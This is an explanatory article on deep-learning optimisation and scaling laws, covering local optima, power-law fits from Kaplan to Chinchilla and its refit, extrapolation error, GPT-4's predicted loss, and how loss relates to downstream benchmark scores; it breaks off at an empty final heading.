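# Scaling, Poor Local Optima, and Why Progress in Deep Learning Is Judged by Trends Rather Than Proofs

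## What training searches for, and how a trend differs from a guarantee

A generative model is a neural network that learns a probability distribution from examples and then produces new examples that resemble them. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do this with text, and diffusion models do it mostly with images. A neural network is a very long formula containing adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is the search for parameter values that make the output fit the data. Developers expect models to improve with more parameters, more data and more compute (the number of arithmetic operations that training takes). They expect this because measured performance has kept improving as training runs have grown, though nobody has proved that the trend must continue.

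### From predicting text to a loss

*Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) states the underlying problem as learning to generate more samples from an unknown distribution, given a finite set of independent samples from it. When a user supplies a prompt, the model has to sample from the narrower distribution of outputs that fit the prompt. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes training as minimising a loss, a single number that measures how far the model's distribution is from that of the data.

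A language model treats text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far. To generate text, the software draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again.

Suppose the model gave probability p to the token that in fact came next. The penalty at that position is −log p. Certainty in the right token costs nothing, a probability of one half costs 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6. The average penalty over N tokens is the cross-entropy loss:

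L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p_θ(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here θ stands for all the parameters. Many papers report perplexity, exp(L), instead of the loss. *Discrete Diffusion Models for Language Generation* (2025) traces the measure to Jelinek and colleagues in 1977 and defines it as the inverse of the geometric mean of the predicted probabilities. Perplexity is easier to picture than the loss. A loss of 2 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4, which *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) explains as roughly the uncertainty of a uniform random choice among seven tokens. Cutting the loss to 1.9 lowers the perplexity to about 6.7. Loss and perplexity always rank two models the same way on the same tokens.

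Pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, lowers this loss over a large body of text. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) contrasts it with post-training, which makes the next-token predictor useful for tasks. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces attempts at a problem, a checker scores them, and training adjusts the parameters to make the rewarded attempts more likely. The parameters still move in small steps along a slope, but the slope is now that of expected reward, and a falling cross-entropy no longer measures progress.

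Nobody wants the lowest possible loss on the training text. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) shows that a model able to represent any function would reach that loss by reproducing the frequencies in its training data. After a long passage that occurs once in the corpus, it would predict with complete certainty the token that followed, and for a passage that isn't in the corpus, the frequencies give no prediction. E, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning*, show the same problem with a much older example, a high-degree polynomial fitted through evenly spaced points on a smooth bump. The error is zero at every point and can be very large in between.

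So researchers judge a model on held-out data, examples that they keep out of training. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), for instance, uses a test set of 1 billion tokens that no model in the study was trained on. Researchers take this precaution for a statistical reason. The average of a fixed quantity over n independent samples typically misses the true average by an amount proportional to 1/√n. This rule applies to the model's loss on held-out data, but E and colleagues point out that it need not apply to the loss on the training data, because training fits the model to those same samples.

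### How gradient descent works, and where it can stop

No one can solve directly for the best setting of billions of parameters. Training starts from random values and improves them a little at a time. At each step the software computes the gradient ∇L, which lists how steeply the loss rises as each parameter increases, and moves every parameter a short way in the opposite direction:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

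The learning rate η sets the length of the step. In practice, each step uses a random batch of the data, and optimisers such as Adam rescale the step for each parameter, but the principle is the same. The procedure uses only the slope at the current point.

That is a limitation, and a function of one parameter is enough to show it:

f(w) = w⁴ − 2w² + 0.3w + 1.5

The graph of f has two valleys. The left one bottoms out near w = −1.04, where f is about 0.19, and the right one near w = 0.96, where f is about 0.79. Between them is a hump that peaks near w = 0.08, where f is 1.51. Suppose a run starts at w = 1.5 with a learning rate of 0.05. The slope there is 7.8, so the first step moves w to 1.11 and lowers f from 2.51 to 0.89. The second step moves w to 1.04, where f is 0.82. The steps then shrink as the slope gets smaller, and the run settles at w = 0.96, in the worse valley. Every step lowered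 f, and nothing along the way showed that there was a better valley to the left.

With a learning rate of 0.2, the first step from the same start crosses the hump to −0.06, and the run ends in the better valley. So which valley gradient descent finds can depend on the step size as well as the function. It also depends on the start, because with small steps, any start to the left of the hump would have led to the better valley.

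The bottom of the left valley is the global minimum, the lowest value anywhere. The bottom of the right valley is a local minimum, a setting from which every small change leaves the loss the same or higher. A global minimum also fits that definition, but the worry is about local minima that are not global. With more than one parameter, there can also be saddle points, where the slope is zero but the surface rises in some directions and falls in others. For example, the function x² − y² has a saddle point at the origin, where it curves up along x and down along y.

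The standard way to tell these apart is by curvature. *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014) classifies points where the slope is zero by the eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives, which are the curvatures along its principal directions. If all the eigenvalues are positive, the point is a local minimum, and if some are positive and some negative, it is a saddle. If some are zero, the test is inconclusive because the surface is flat, to second order, along some direction.

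A plateau is a region where the loss hardly changes. *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) analyses one kind of perfectly flat plateau, made by taking a small network at a point of zero slope and splitting one of its neurons into copies that share its output. Every way of sharing the output gives the same function, so the single point becomes a flat sheet in the larger network's parameter space. Depending on the case, that sheet consists of local minima, saddles, or both. All three appear as a flat line on a chart of loss against training time, so the chart alone doesn't show whether the run is finished or just slow.

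Even reaching a global minimum of the training loss does not guarantee a good network. Modern networks are often over-parameterised, meaning they have more parameters than they need to fit the training data. E and colleagues note that such a network often has infinitely many global minima, and that some of them perform very badly on new data.

### Three meanings of "local optimum"

People who say that deep learning is "stuck in a local optimum" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

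**A point where optimisation stops** is the meaning used in the two-valley example, and it is a claim about slopes and curvatures. *Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks* (2024) reports a test of this claim on one small network. At the end of training, the experimenters nudged all the parameters at random by tiny amounts, 5,000 times over, and the loss rose every time, which agreed with their theory's prediction of a local minimum there. Without the theory, and in a network with billions of parameters, the same test would be much weaker, since the loss would also rise on nearly every random nudge at a saddle with a handful of downhill directions among billions of uphill ones. This is why people use the looser term *poor local optimum* for a solution on which training settles although a clearly better one exists for the same model. Finding the better solution is enough to show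 that the term applies.

A network can score well and still be badly built. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of small networks that draw the same picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. The other was trained by ordinary gradient descent to reproduce the finished picture. Because the inputs are just positions, the activity of each internal neuron can also be viewed as a picture. The bred networks have regular parts that follow the symmetry of the subject, while the networks trained by gradient descent split single concepts into disconnected pieces and mix separate concepts together.

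No test of outputs, even on held-out inputs, could find this difference, because the picture already shows the network's response to every possible input. The evidence has to come from the network's internals, or from what happens when someone changes the network or trains it further. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of the second kind. They trained a small transformer (the standard architecture of language models) on division modulo 97, a task on which it first memorises its examples and much later "groks" the rule. They then tried adding a second network that rewards regular internal patterns during training. In one run without the second network, the transformer fitted its training examples within 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to generalise. With the best version of the second network, the median run needed about 12 times fewer steps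 to generalise than the median ordinary run. This figure counts only the transformer's steps, not the computation used to train the second network.

These are toy networks, and Kumar and colleagues only hypothesize that the same disorder holds back large language models. Calling the disorder a local optimum is also imprecise, since a badly built network's loss may be about as low as it can go.

A "local optimum" can also describe a field stuck on a research approach that small changes do not improve. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (Mabrok, 2026) likens science to gradient descent, in which no small modification of the current framework helps much, yet a fundamentally different framework would do better. This is an analogy, and no one has a way to compute the "explanatory cost" that science is supposed to be reducing. Llion Jones, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the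 transformer, made a similar criticism of AI research in a talk that VentureBeat reported. Jones recalled that researchers endlessly adjusted recurrent networks, the previous architecture, until the transformer made that work look irrelevant, and worried that the field is now doing the same with transformers.

Deep learning could be a poor local optimum, and the convincing evidence would be a rival approach that does better for the same compute. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that ideas often win because they suit the available machines, and cites the decades for which neural networks lagged until researchers borrowed graphics chips to train them. But Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether a losing idea would have succeeded on other hardware. Popular AI (2026), in *Study of 7.2 million papers*, describes a preprint by Lu and colleagues suggesting that breakthroughs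 draw research towards the winning approach. This is evidence about how widely people are searching, but it doesn't show whether there is anything better to find.

The other half of the claim, that small changes no longer help, is easier to test, and some evidence goes against it. In *The End of AI Frontiers* (2026), John Langford, who left Microsoft after a reorganisation and disagrees with what he calls its scaling-only philosophy, cites experiments at ByteDance in which a modified transformer might match an ordinary model twice its size. If the result holds up, transformers were not at a local optimum in Mabrok's sense.

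### Power laws, and three kinds of claim

In the curves used to argue for scale, each point is the final loss of a different training run, plotted against model size, amount of data or compute. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual finding that, within one family of architectures, the final loss follows a power law in each of these quantities.

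A power law has the form L = a·x^(−b). Take a = 4 and b = 0.1. At x = 1 the loss is 4.00, at 10 it is 3.18, at 100 it is 2.52 and at 1,000 it is 2.00. Each tenfold increase in x multiplies the loss by the same factor, 0.79, so the absolute gains shrink. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = log a − b·log x, which is a straight line with slope −b. That is why these charts use logarithmic scales on both axes. A straight line on one of them can therefore describe a trend in which further reductions in loss of the same size require much larger increases in x.

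Each point on such a chart is a measurement of one model's loss on a particular sample of held-out text. The measurement could be wrong if some of the test text leaked into the training data, or if the sample was too small or unlike the text that matters.

An extrapolated fit continues a line past the last measured point. It can be wrong even if every measurement was right, because the relation may change outside the measured range. Compare the power law above with the formula 1.5 + 2.5·x^(−0.194), which levels off at 1.5. Between x = 1 and x = 100 they differ by at most 3 per cent, so noisy measurements could easily fail to distinguish them. At x = 1,000,000 the power law gives 1.00 and the other formula gives 1.67. No theory yet determines which candidate curve is right in realistic cases. Simon and colleagues write that "we still do not know" why the loss follows a power law at all or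 what fixes the exponent.

A theorem guarantees that its conclusion holds whenever its assumptions do, so no later training run can overturn it. For example, one can prove that gradient descent on f from w = 1.5 ends at 0.96 if the steps are small enough. The run with a learning rate of 0.2 ended elsewhere, but it does not contradict the theorem because its steps were too large. Even when the proof is sound, the theorem's assumptions may not describe the network being trained, or its bound may be too loose to rule anything out.

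## How loss falls with model size, data and compute

Researchers have tested extrapolation most carefully on pretraining loss. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that relates a model's loss to its size, data or compute. Most of what developers believe about these laws goes back to three papers from 2020 to 2022. The third corrected the first on how to divide a fixed compute budget between a bigger model and more data, a choice with large practical consequences.

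### The first laws for language

At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the team kept 660 million tokens aside for testing. As long as nothing else was in short supply, the test loss followed a power law in each of three quantities:

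L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters, not counting those in the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. D is the number of training tokens. C is compute in petaflop-days (one petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations). The third law assumes that the developer picks the best model size for each amount of compute.

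The fits covered about six orders of magnitude in model size and eight in compute, but only a little over two in data. The exponents are small, so doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by 5 per cent. Halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters or, by the third law, about a million times as much compute. The shape of the network had little effect by comparison, and a wide network with 6 layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of a narrower one with 48.

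Kaplan and colleagues also found from these measurements that the best model size grows with compute, C, as C^0.73. This implied that a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about five times larger on only about twice as much data, and stop well before the loss levels off.

In all three formulas, loss keeps falling towards zero, which is impossible for real text because most passages can continue in more than one way. The first formula gives a loss of 1 at 88 trillion parameters and even less beyond that. Kaplan and colleagues knew this, and they also found that their laws contradict each other. Under the recipe, data grows so slowly with compute that, by the data law, loss can fall only as about C^(−0.03), but the compute law has it falling as C^(−0.05). They cross at around 10,000 petaflop-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, with a loss of about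 1.7. At least one of the laws had to fail by that point. It looked very far away in 2020, but within two years DeepMind had trained a model with about 6,800 petaflop-days.

### Images, video and mathematics

The curves could have been a peculiarity of text. Later in 2020 an overlapping team at OpenAI, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained transformers on images, video, captioned images and computer-generated mathematics problems. They turned each kind of data into a sequence of tokens and trained the model to predict the next one. The loss again fell smoothly, but for most of this data the curves visibly bent, and the team added a constant:

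L(x) = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α

Here x is either model size or compute. L∞ is the irreducible loss, the level the curve approaches as x grows without limit, and the rest is the reducible loss. Cross-entropy is the sum of the randomness in the data (its entropy) and a penalty for the difference between the model's distribution and the true one. Nobody has shown that an unlimited transformer with unlimited data could match the true distribution exactly, but if it could, L∞ would be the entropy and the reducible loss would be the penalty.

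The exponents varied a lot. For images shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels, the reducible loss fell as C^(−0.19), so halving it took about 38 times the compute. At 32 × 32 pixels, it fell as C^(−0.10), and halving it took about 1,000 times the compute. On the 8 × 8 images, models with about a billion parameters had learned nearly all there was to learn. Henighan and colleagues extrapolated the fits to estimate the compute needed to reduce the reducible loss to one nat per image (a nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit). They estimated about 1,900 petaflop-days at 8 × 8 and 2.7 × 10²⁶ at 32 × 32. The second figure is not a literal forecast, but it shows how much harder more detailed data can be to model.

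There is also some reason to doubt the fitted floors. The model-size and compute curves gave matching floors for most types of data, but for mathematics one floor was 0.28 and the other 0.14. The team thought a regularisation setting might explain the difference. For language, they could not get a meaningful estimate, even with results from GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model.

The mathematics models also showed a limit to the benefit of size. Larger models did better on problems harder than any in the training data, but only because they were better on the training problems. Models of different sizes that did equally well on ordinary problems did about equally well on the harder ones.

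### Chinchilla and the division of compute

Henighan and colleagues found that the best model size grew as about C^0.7 in every domain, which seemed to confirm the advice to put most of a growing compute budget into model size. Developers followed that advice with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on about the same amount of data.

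Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that the large language models of the time were far too large for their data. They trained over 400 language models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split of compute between model size and data in three ways. First, they trained each size of model for several different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each, so that a bigger model saw fewer tokens. An intermediate size had the lowest loss for each budget, because smaller models had too few parameters and larger ones were trained too briefly. Third, they fitted a formula to all the final losses. All three methods implied that size and data should grow at about the same rate, so ten times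 the compute should go into a model about three times larger with about three times the data.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the two teams' disagreement to the learning rate. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, and the loss drops as they do, so the loss partway through a long run is higher than the final loss of a run planned to end at that point. The 2020 team had used one schedule length for every model, which made short training look worse than it was and skewed their estimate of how fast data should grow.

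Another explanation is the way one counts parameters. One of the smallest networks of 2020 had two layers of width 128, with about 390,000 parameters in the layers and another 6.4 million in the embedding table. In a network with the shape of GPT-2 (48 layers of width 1,600), the table holds only about 5 per cent of the parameters. From the smaller network to the larger, the parameter count grows 3,750-fold without the table and about 230-fold with it, so leaving the table out makes size seem to grow much faster with compute. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, reproduced the disagreement in transformers with only two layers, just by including or excluding the embedding parameters.

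Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their advice on one large model, Chinchilla. It used about the same compute as Gopher but had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many, and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, over four times as many. It had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a varied collection of text, and did better on most tasks. Chinchilla took about 200 times the compute of the largest of the nine budgets, so this was a real test of their prediction. But it was a single comparison, and other differences may have helped Chinchilla. It used a slightly better optimiser, and its larger training set was more likely to include some of the test passages.

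*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the resulting rule of thumb, 20 training tokens per parameter, gives the lowest training loss for a fixed amount of training compute but ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards. A developer who expects heavy use may prefer a smaller model trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Such a model takes more compute to train to a given loss, but less to produce each answer. A modern model trained on hundreds of tokens per parameter is therefore not evidence against the Chinchilla result.

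### The formula, and the best split

The third method used a formula that covers size and data together:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, even with perfect training. B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of D tokens. One can always write the loss as a sum of three such parts, but Hoffmann and colleagues had to assume that the second part depends only on N, that the third depends only on D, and that both are power laws.

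Compute ties N and D together. Running a transformer on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the gradient takes about four more. Training therefore costs C ≈ 6ND operations. With C fixed, D must equal C/(6N), and the part of the loss above the floor is

A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

The first term falls as N grows, and the second rises because a larger model leaves less compute for data. At the minimum the derivative with respect to N is zero. Multiplying that condition by N and putting D back in gives

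α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

In words, at the best split an extra 1 per cent of parameters lowers the loss by as much as an extra 1 per cent of tokens. Solving for N and D:

N = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β))

G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, model size N and data D both grow as the square root of compute. If β is smaller than α, data has to grow faster than model size.

The published coefficients are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, with N = 70 billion and D = 1.4 trillion, the size term is 0.083 and the data term is 0.163, so the predicted loss is 1.94. For Gopher, the predicted loss is 1.99, of which 0.25 is due to limited data and only 0.05 to limited size, which suggests that Gopher was trained on too little data for its size.

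If both the model and the data were ten times larger than Chinchilla's, the size term would fall to 0.038 and the data term to 0.086, for a loss of 1.81. This hundredfold increase in compute would lower the loss by about 0.12 and the perplexity from 6.9 to 6.1.

However, the formula's published coefficients imply that Chinchilla was too large for its compute budget and trained on too little data. At Chinchilla's size, α times the size term is 0.028 and β times the data term is 0.046, so a small percentage increase in data would have lowered the loss more than the same percentage increase in parameters. For the same compute, the formula predicts the lowest loss at about 32 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens, which is over 90 tokens per parameter instead of Chinchilla's 20.

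### The refit

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found out why. They did not have the original measurements, so they took them from a chart in the paper, reading each run's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. This recovered 240 usable runs, with losses accurate to about 0.01. Fitting the same formula to them gave

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

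The published coefficients were wrong for two reasons. First, rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflated the data term by about 13 per cent for a typical dataset. The unrounded value survived in comments in the paper's source files. Second, the program fitting the curve stopped before it had found the best coefficients available, much as gradient descent can on a plateau. The original team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers small enough to trigger the program's stopping rule too early. The team later confirmed this mistake.

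The same mistake made the original error bars too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that justifying error bars that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

The table compares all three sets of coefficients on the same cases. The first four rows show predicted losses, and the last row shows the split of Chinchilla's compute that minimizes predicted loss under each fit.

| Model and data | Published fit, rounded | Published fit, unrounded | Refit |
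|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 2.58 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens | 1.81 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Unlimited size and data | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Best split of Chinchilla's compute | 32 billion, 3.0 trillion | 41 billion, 2.4 trillion | 73 billion, 1.3 trillion |

In the first row, which is well inside the range of the measurements, the unrounded original and the refit agree to two decimal places, but they diverge further out. In the third row, the original predicts a loss of 1.81 for a model that someone could build, while the refit estimates that no model of this kind can get below 1.82. That estimate has a standard error of 0.03, so it doesn't rule out 1.81, but the two fits disagree about how much further loss can fall. The refit also recommends almost exactly the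 model that DeepMind trained, in line with the first two of the original three methods, which is good evidence that it is the better fit.

None of these losses carries over to another developer's model. They depend on the text and on how the developer cuts it into tokens.

### Why errors grow with distance

Suppose the true relation is a pure power law, and a developer measures the loss at 1 and 10 units of compute, then extends the line to 10,000. On logarithmic scales the target is four times as far from the first measurement as the second is, so the prediction is L(10)⁴/L(1)³. If the second measurement is 1 per cent too high, the prediction is about 4 per cent too high. If the first is also 1 per cent too low, the error grows to about 7 per cent. Over this range a tenfold increase in compute often lowers the loss by only about 10 per cent, so an error of 7 per cent is serious.

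More runs shrink the error, and spreading them over a wider range helps more. Including a floor in the formula increases the error again, because the floor hardly affects the loss until the curve starts to bend. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Small-Scale Experiments* by fitting the formula to several independent samples, each with 128 training runs on models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The fitted curves agreed closely near the data but diverged beyond it, and the estimated floors varied widely. At very large scale, the predicted loss is almost entirely the floor, so comparing two designs there mostly means comparing two imprecise estimates of their floors.

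Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a workable range. When they fitted a curve to each design separately, the older design looked likely to win eventually, at scales nobody had tested. But the newer design stayed ahead throughout when they fitted the same measurements and required both curves to level off at the same loss. They favoured the newer design, partly because it did better at scales close to those tested, where the fits are most reliable, and partly because it was much easier to tune.

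Tuning, the search for good settings such as the learning rate, mattered more than any other part of the method. A scaling law describes the loss with the best settings at each model size. When Lourie and colleagues tried only 4 combinations of settings per size, no law was visible. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models were the most sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of random settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. Trying too few settings therefore makes small models look worse than they are, which changes the slope of the fitted line.

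Lourie and colleagues cite a survey by Li and colleagues (2025) that found many published scaling laws hard to reproduce, and those based on models under about 100 million parameters unreliable. Their own results are more encouraging, since a law fitted to well-tuned small models predicted the loss of a model about eight times larger than any in the fit. But few published studies have searched settings this thoroughly.

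Barkeshli and colleagues found that the Chinchilla formula often fits noticeably worse than separate curves for size and data, or than a small neural network that predicts the loss from both. They also found that leaving out the floor can make an exponent less than half its proper value. The two curves compared earlier, 4·x^(−0.1) and 1.5 + 2.5·x^(−0.194), nearly match, even though the one with a floor has an exponent nearly twice as large. A reader comparing exponents from different papers should first check whether both fits include a floor.

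### Predicting GPT-4

Despite these difficulties, long-range extrapolation has worked in at least one published case. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two predictions about the company's largest model at the time.

Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on the company's internal code, which was not in the training data. The team fitted L(C) = a·C^b + c, where C is training compute, b is negative and c is the floor, to the losses of smaller models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They used no partial results from the GPT-4 run, and its final loss was very close to the curve.

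OpenAI's second prediction was of GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, based on smaller models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. For each group, it extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate from the smaller models to GPT-4, and it registered the predictions before GPT-4's training ended. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and four others were nearly as accurate. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

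The curve was extended a long way, across four orders of magnitude, and the timing rules out fitting it after the fact. But the evidence is weaker because outsiders can't check it. OpenAI published neither GPT-4's size nor its compute, and the charts give compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. The coding result also covers only problems that small models could sometimes solve, since nobody can estimate a trend from pass rates of zero.

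OpenAI says it wanted predictable scaling because a training run of GPT-4's size is too expensive to repeat with different settings. The team therefore spent much of the project building training methods that behave the same way at every scale, which is partly why the curve is smooth.

### What has to work before scaling does

For a long time, making a network bigger often failed. Loss falls predictably with scale only when the objective, data, architecture, optimiser and infrastructure all work well enough that none limits the others. A weakness in any one can flatten the loss curve or end the training run.

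For loss to keep falling with scale, the objective has to keep rewarding a better model. Next-token prediction does, because a model lowers the cross-entropy by giving more accurate probabilities, and there is nearly always some rarer pattern left to learn. Classification leaves less to learn. A network that distinguishes cats from dogs in photographs may need only a few features, and once it has them, learning anything else about the pictures does little to lower the loss.

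Good data has structure at every level of difficulty, from common word pairs to arguments that run over many pages. If the data is too simple, a modest model learns everything in it, as happened with the 8 × 8 images. If most of it is noise, a larger model has nothing more to learn. Rare patterns also need to appear often enough, and in enough different forms, that learning the pattern works better than memorising each case. Large collections of ordinary text seem to meet these conditions with little extra work. A scaling law describes only the loss on a particular kind of text, so it doesn't show whether the patterns in that text are the ones users care about.

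An architecture must be able to represent those patterns and stay trainable as it grows. Kaplan and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older recurrent design. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage equally well but did worse on later ones, where there was more earlier text to use. Staying trainable depends partly on keeping numbers in range. The sum of n random inputs to a neuron grows as √n, so a design that works at one width can overflow at a greater one, and over many layers the gradient can explode or vanish. Normalisation layers help, as do residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that signals have a direct path through the network.

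The optimiser has to keep reducing the loss throughout a long run. Plain gradient descent with one learning rate for every parameter does badly on large transformers, so developers use Adam and its successors. The learning-rate schedule also matters. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the final loss was clearly higher when the learning rate was set to decay over a run more than 25 per cent longer than the actual one.

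Finally, the infrastructure has to spread one calculation over thousands of chips without corrupting it, feed them data, and catch numerical problems early. Most of the difficulty is now in the infrastructure, and some of the worst bugs appear only at large scale.

One such bug is an information leak. During training the software processes a whole passage at once, and it must prevent the prediction at each position from using any later token. Networks called mixtures of experts can break this rule slightly. Each layer has many specialised sub-networks, and in some designs every sub-network picks the tokens in the passage that suit it best. Whether it picks a given token then depends partly on later tokens, so the choice reveals a little about them. A small model lacks the capacity to find and use so weak a signal and trains normally, but a large model learns to use it. The large model's loss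 falls because of the leak, and the model fails when it has to write text, since the later tokens do not exist yet. The loss on held-out text does not reveal the problem if the software computes it in the same way, and neither does a curve fitted to the small models.

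## Whether lower loss means better performance on tasks

People use language models to get correct answers or working code, and lower loss matters to them only if it comes with better results. Researchers call these uses downstream tasks, to distinguish them from predicting held-out text. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding scores was mostly accurate, but forecasts of downstream performance fail much more often than forecasts of loss.

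### From compute to loss to score

Developers usually predict a large model's task score in two steps. They predict its loss from its compute, then convert that loss into a score using a second curve, fitted to smaller models they have already tested. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this for Llama 3. Meta predicted the loss on the correct answers to the test questions, then used an S-shaped curve to convert it into accuracy.

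There is good reason to use loss to predict performance on tasks. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same text and tested them repeatedly during training on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size, but they all shared one corpus, one tokeniser and one architecture. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared 18 reasoning models from six families. Loss on ordinary web text predicted scores on six hard benchmarks poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

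A lower loss may not mean better performance on a task, partly because the average loss weighs every token equally. Suppose a worked solution has 100 tokens, and whether the answer is right depends on one of them. Raising that token's probability from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the average loss by 0.022. Raising the probability of all 100 tokens by 2.2 per cent lowers it by the same amount but makes a correct answer hardly any more likely.

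An error in either step can spoil the forecast. Take a test with four options per question, so that guessing scores 25 per cent, and suppose that the true relation between score and loss L is

score = 0.25 + 0.75/(1 + e^(10(L − 2)))

A model with a loss of 2.0 scores 62.5 per cent. If the first step puts the loss at 2.05, an error of 2.5 per cent, the forecast score falls by nine points to 53 per cent. The forecast can also be wrong when the first step is perfect, if the developer's curve has 1.9 in place of the 2. Both curves give about 25 per cent at a loss of 2.5, so the developer can't tell which one is right from small models with losses like that. At a loss of 1.9, they are 17 points apart.

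### Forty-six tasks re-examined

How often does the second step work? Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to results that Gadre and colleagues had published in 2024 for models of various sizes on 46 tasks, many of them standard benchmarks. They looked for tasks where the score is close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, for example

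score = a·exp(c·L) + b

Lourie and colleagues found that performance improved predictably as loss fell on 18 of 46 tasks, or 39 per cent. The other 28 fell into five groups. On some, models got worse as the loss fell (inverse scaling), and on others the curve changed direction (nonmonotonic scaling). Some tasks improved but with a lot of scatter, and some had no trend at all. In the last group, which they call breakthrough scaling, scores followed an S-shaped curve, whose early, flat part gives little indication of when scores will rise.

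Lourie and colleagues also found that the choice of validation data can reverse a comparison between training corpora. Researchers comparing models trained on different text have to measure every model's loss on the same held-out text, and there is no obvious right choice. The paper compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, another open collection. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of a description, both groups followed the same curve of score against loss when the validation text was C4. When it was code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed to score much better at the same loss. On CoQA, which consists of questions asked in conversation, the RedPajama models looked better when the validation text was C4, but the C4 models looked better when it was code.

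Switching the validation text changed the models' losses but not their scores, so the points on the chart only moved sideways. A plausible explanation is that the C4 models had seen little code, so their loss on code was high for their general ability, which made their scores look more impressive for that loss.

At least some irregular scaling comes from how researchers measure performance rather than from the models. Ten of the tasks also appear in a 2025 study by Magnusson and colleagues, and the two studies sometimes disagree about the shape of the curve. CommonsenseQA scaled nonmonotonically in the first study but followed a clean scaling law in the second, which used a different number of answer choices, among other changes. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, had no visible trend in the second study, but only because the models covered too narrow a range of losses.

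Lourie and colleagues point out that their evidence comes from two projects, which may share biases, and that they have shown only that downstream laws are unreliable "under current practice". Training neural networks was also unreliable until researchers learned how to do it well. The 39 per cent figure describes one collection of tasks, and a different collection would give a different figure.

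### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

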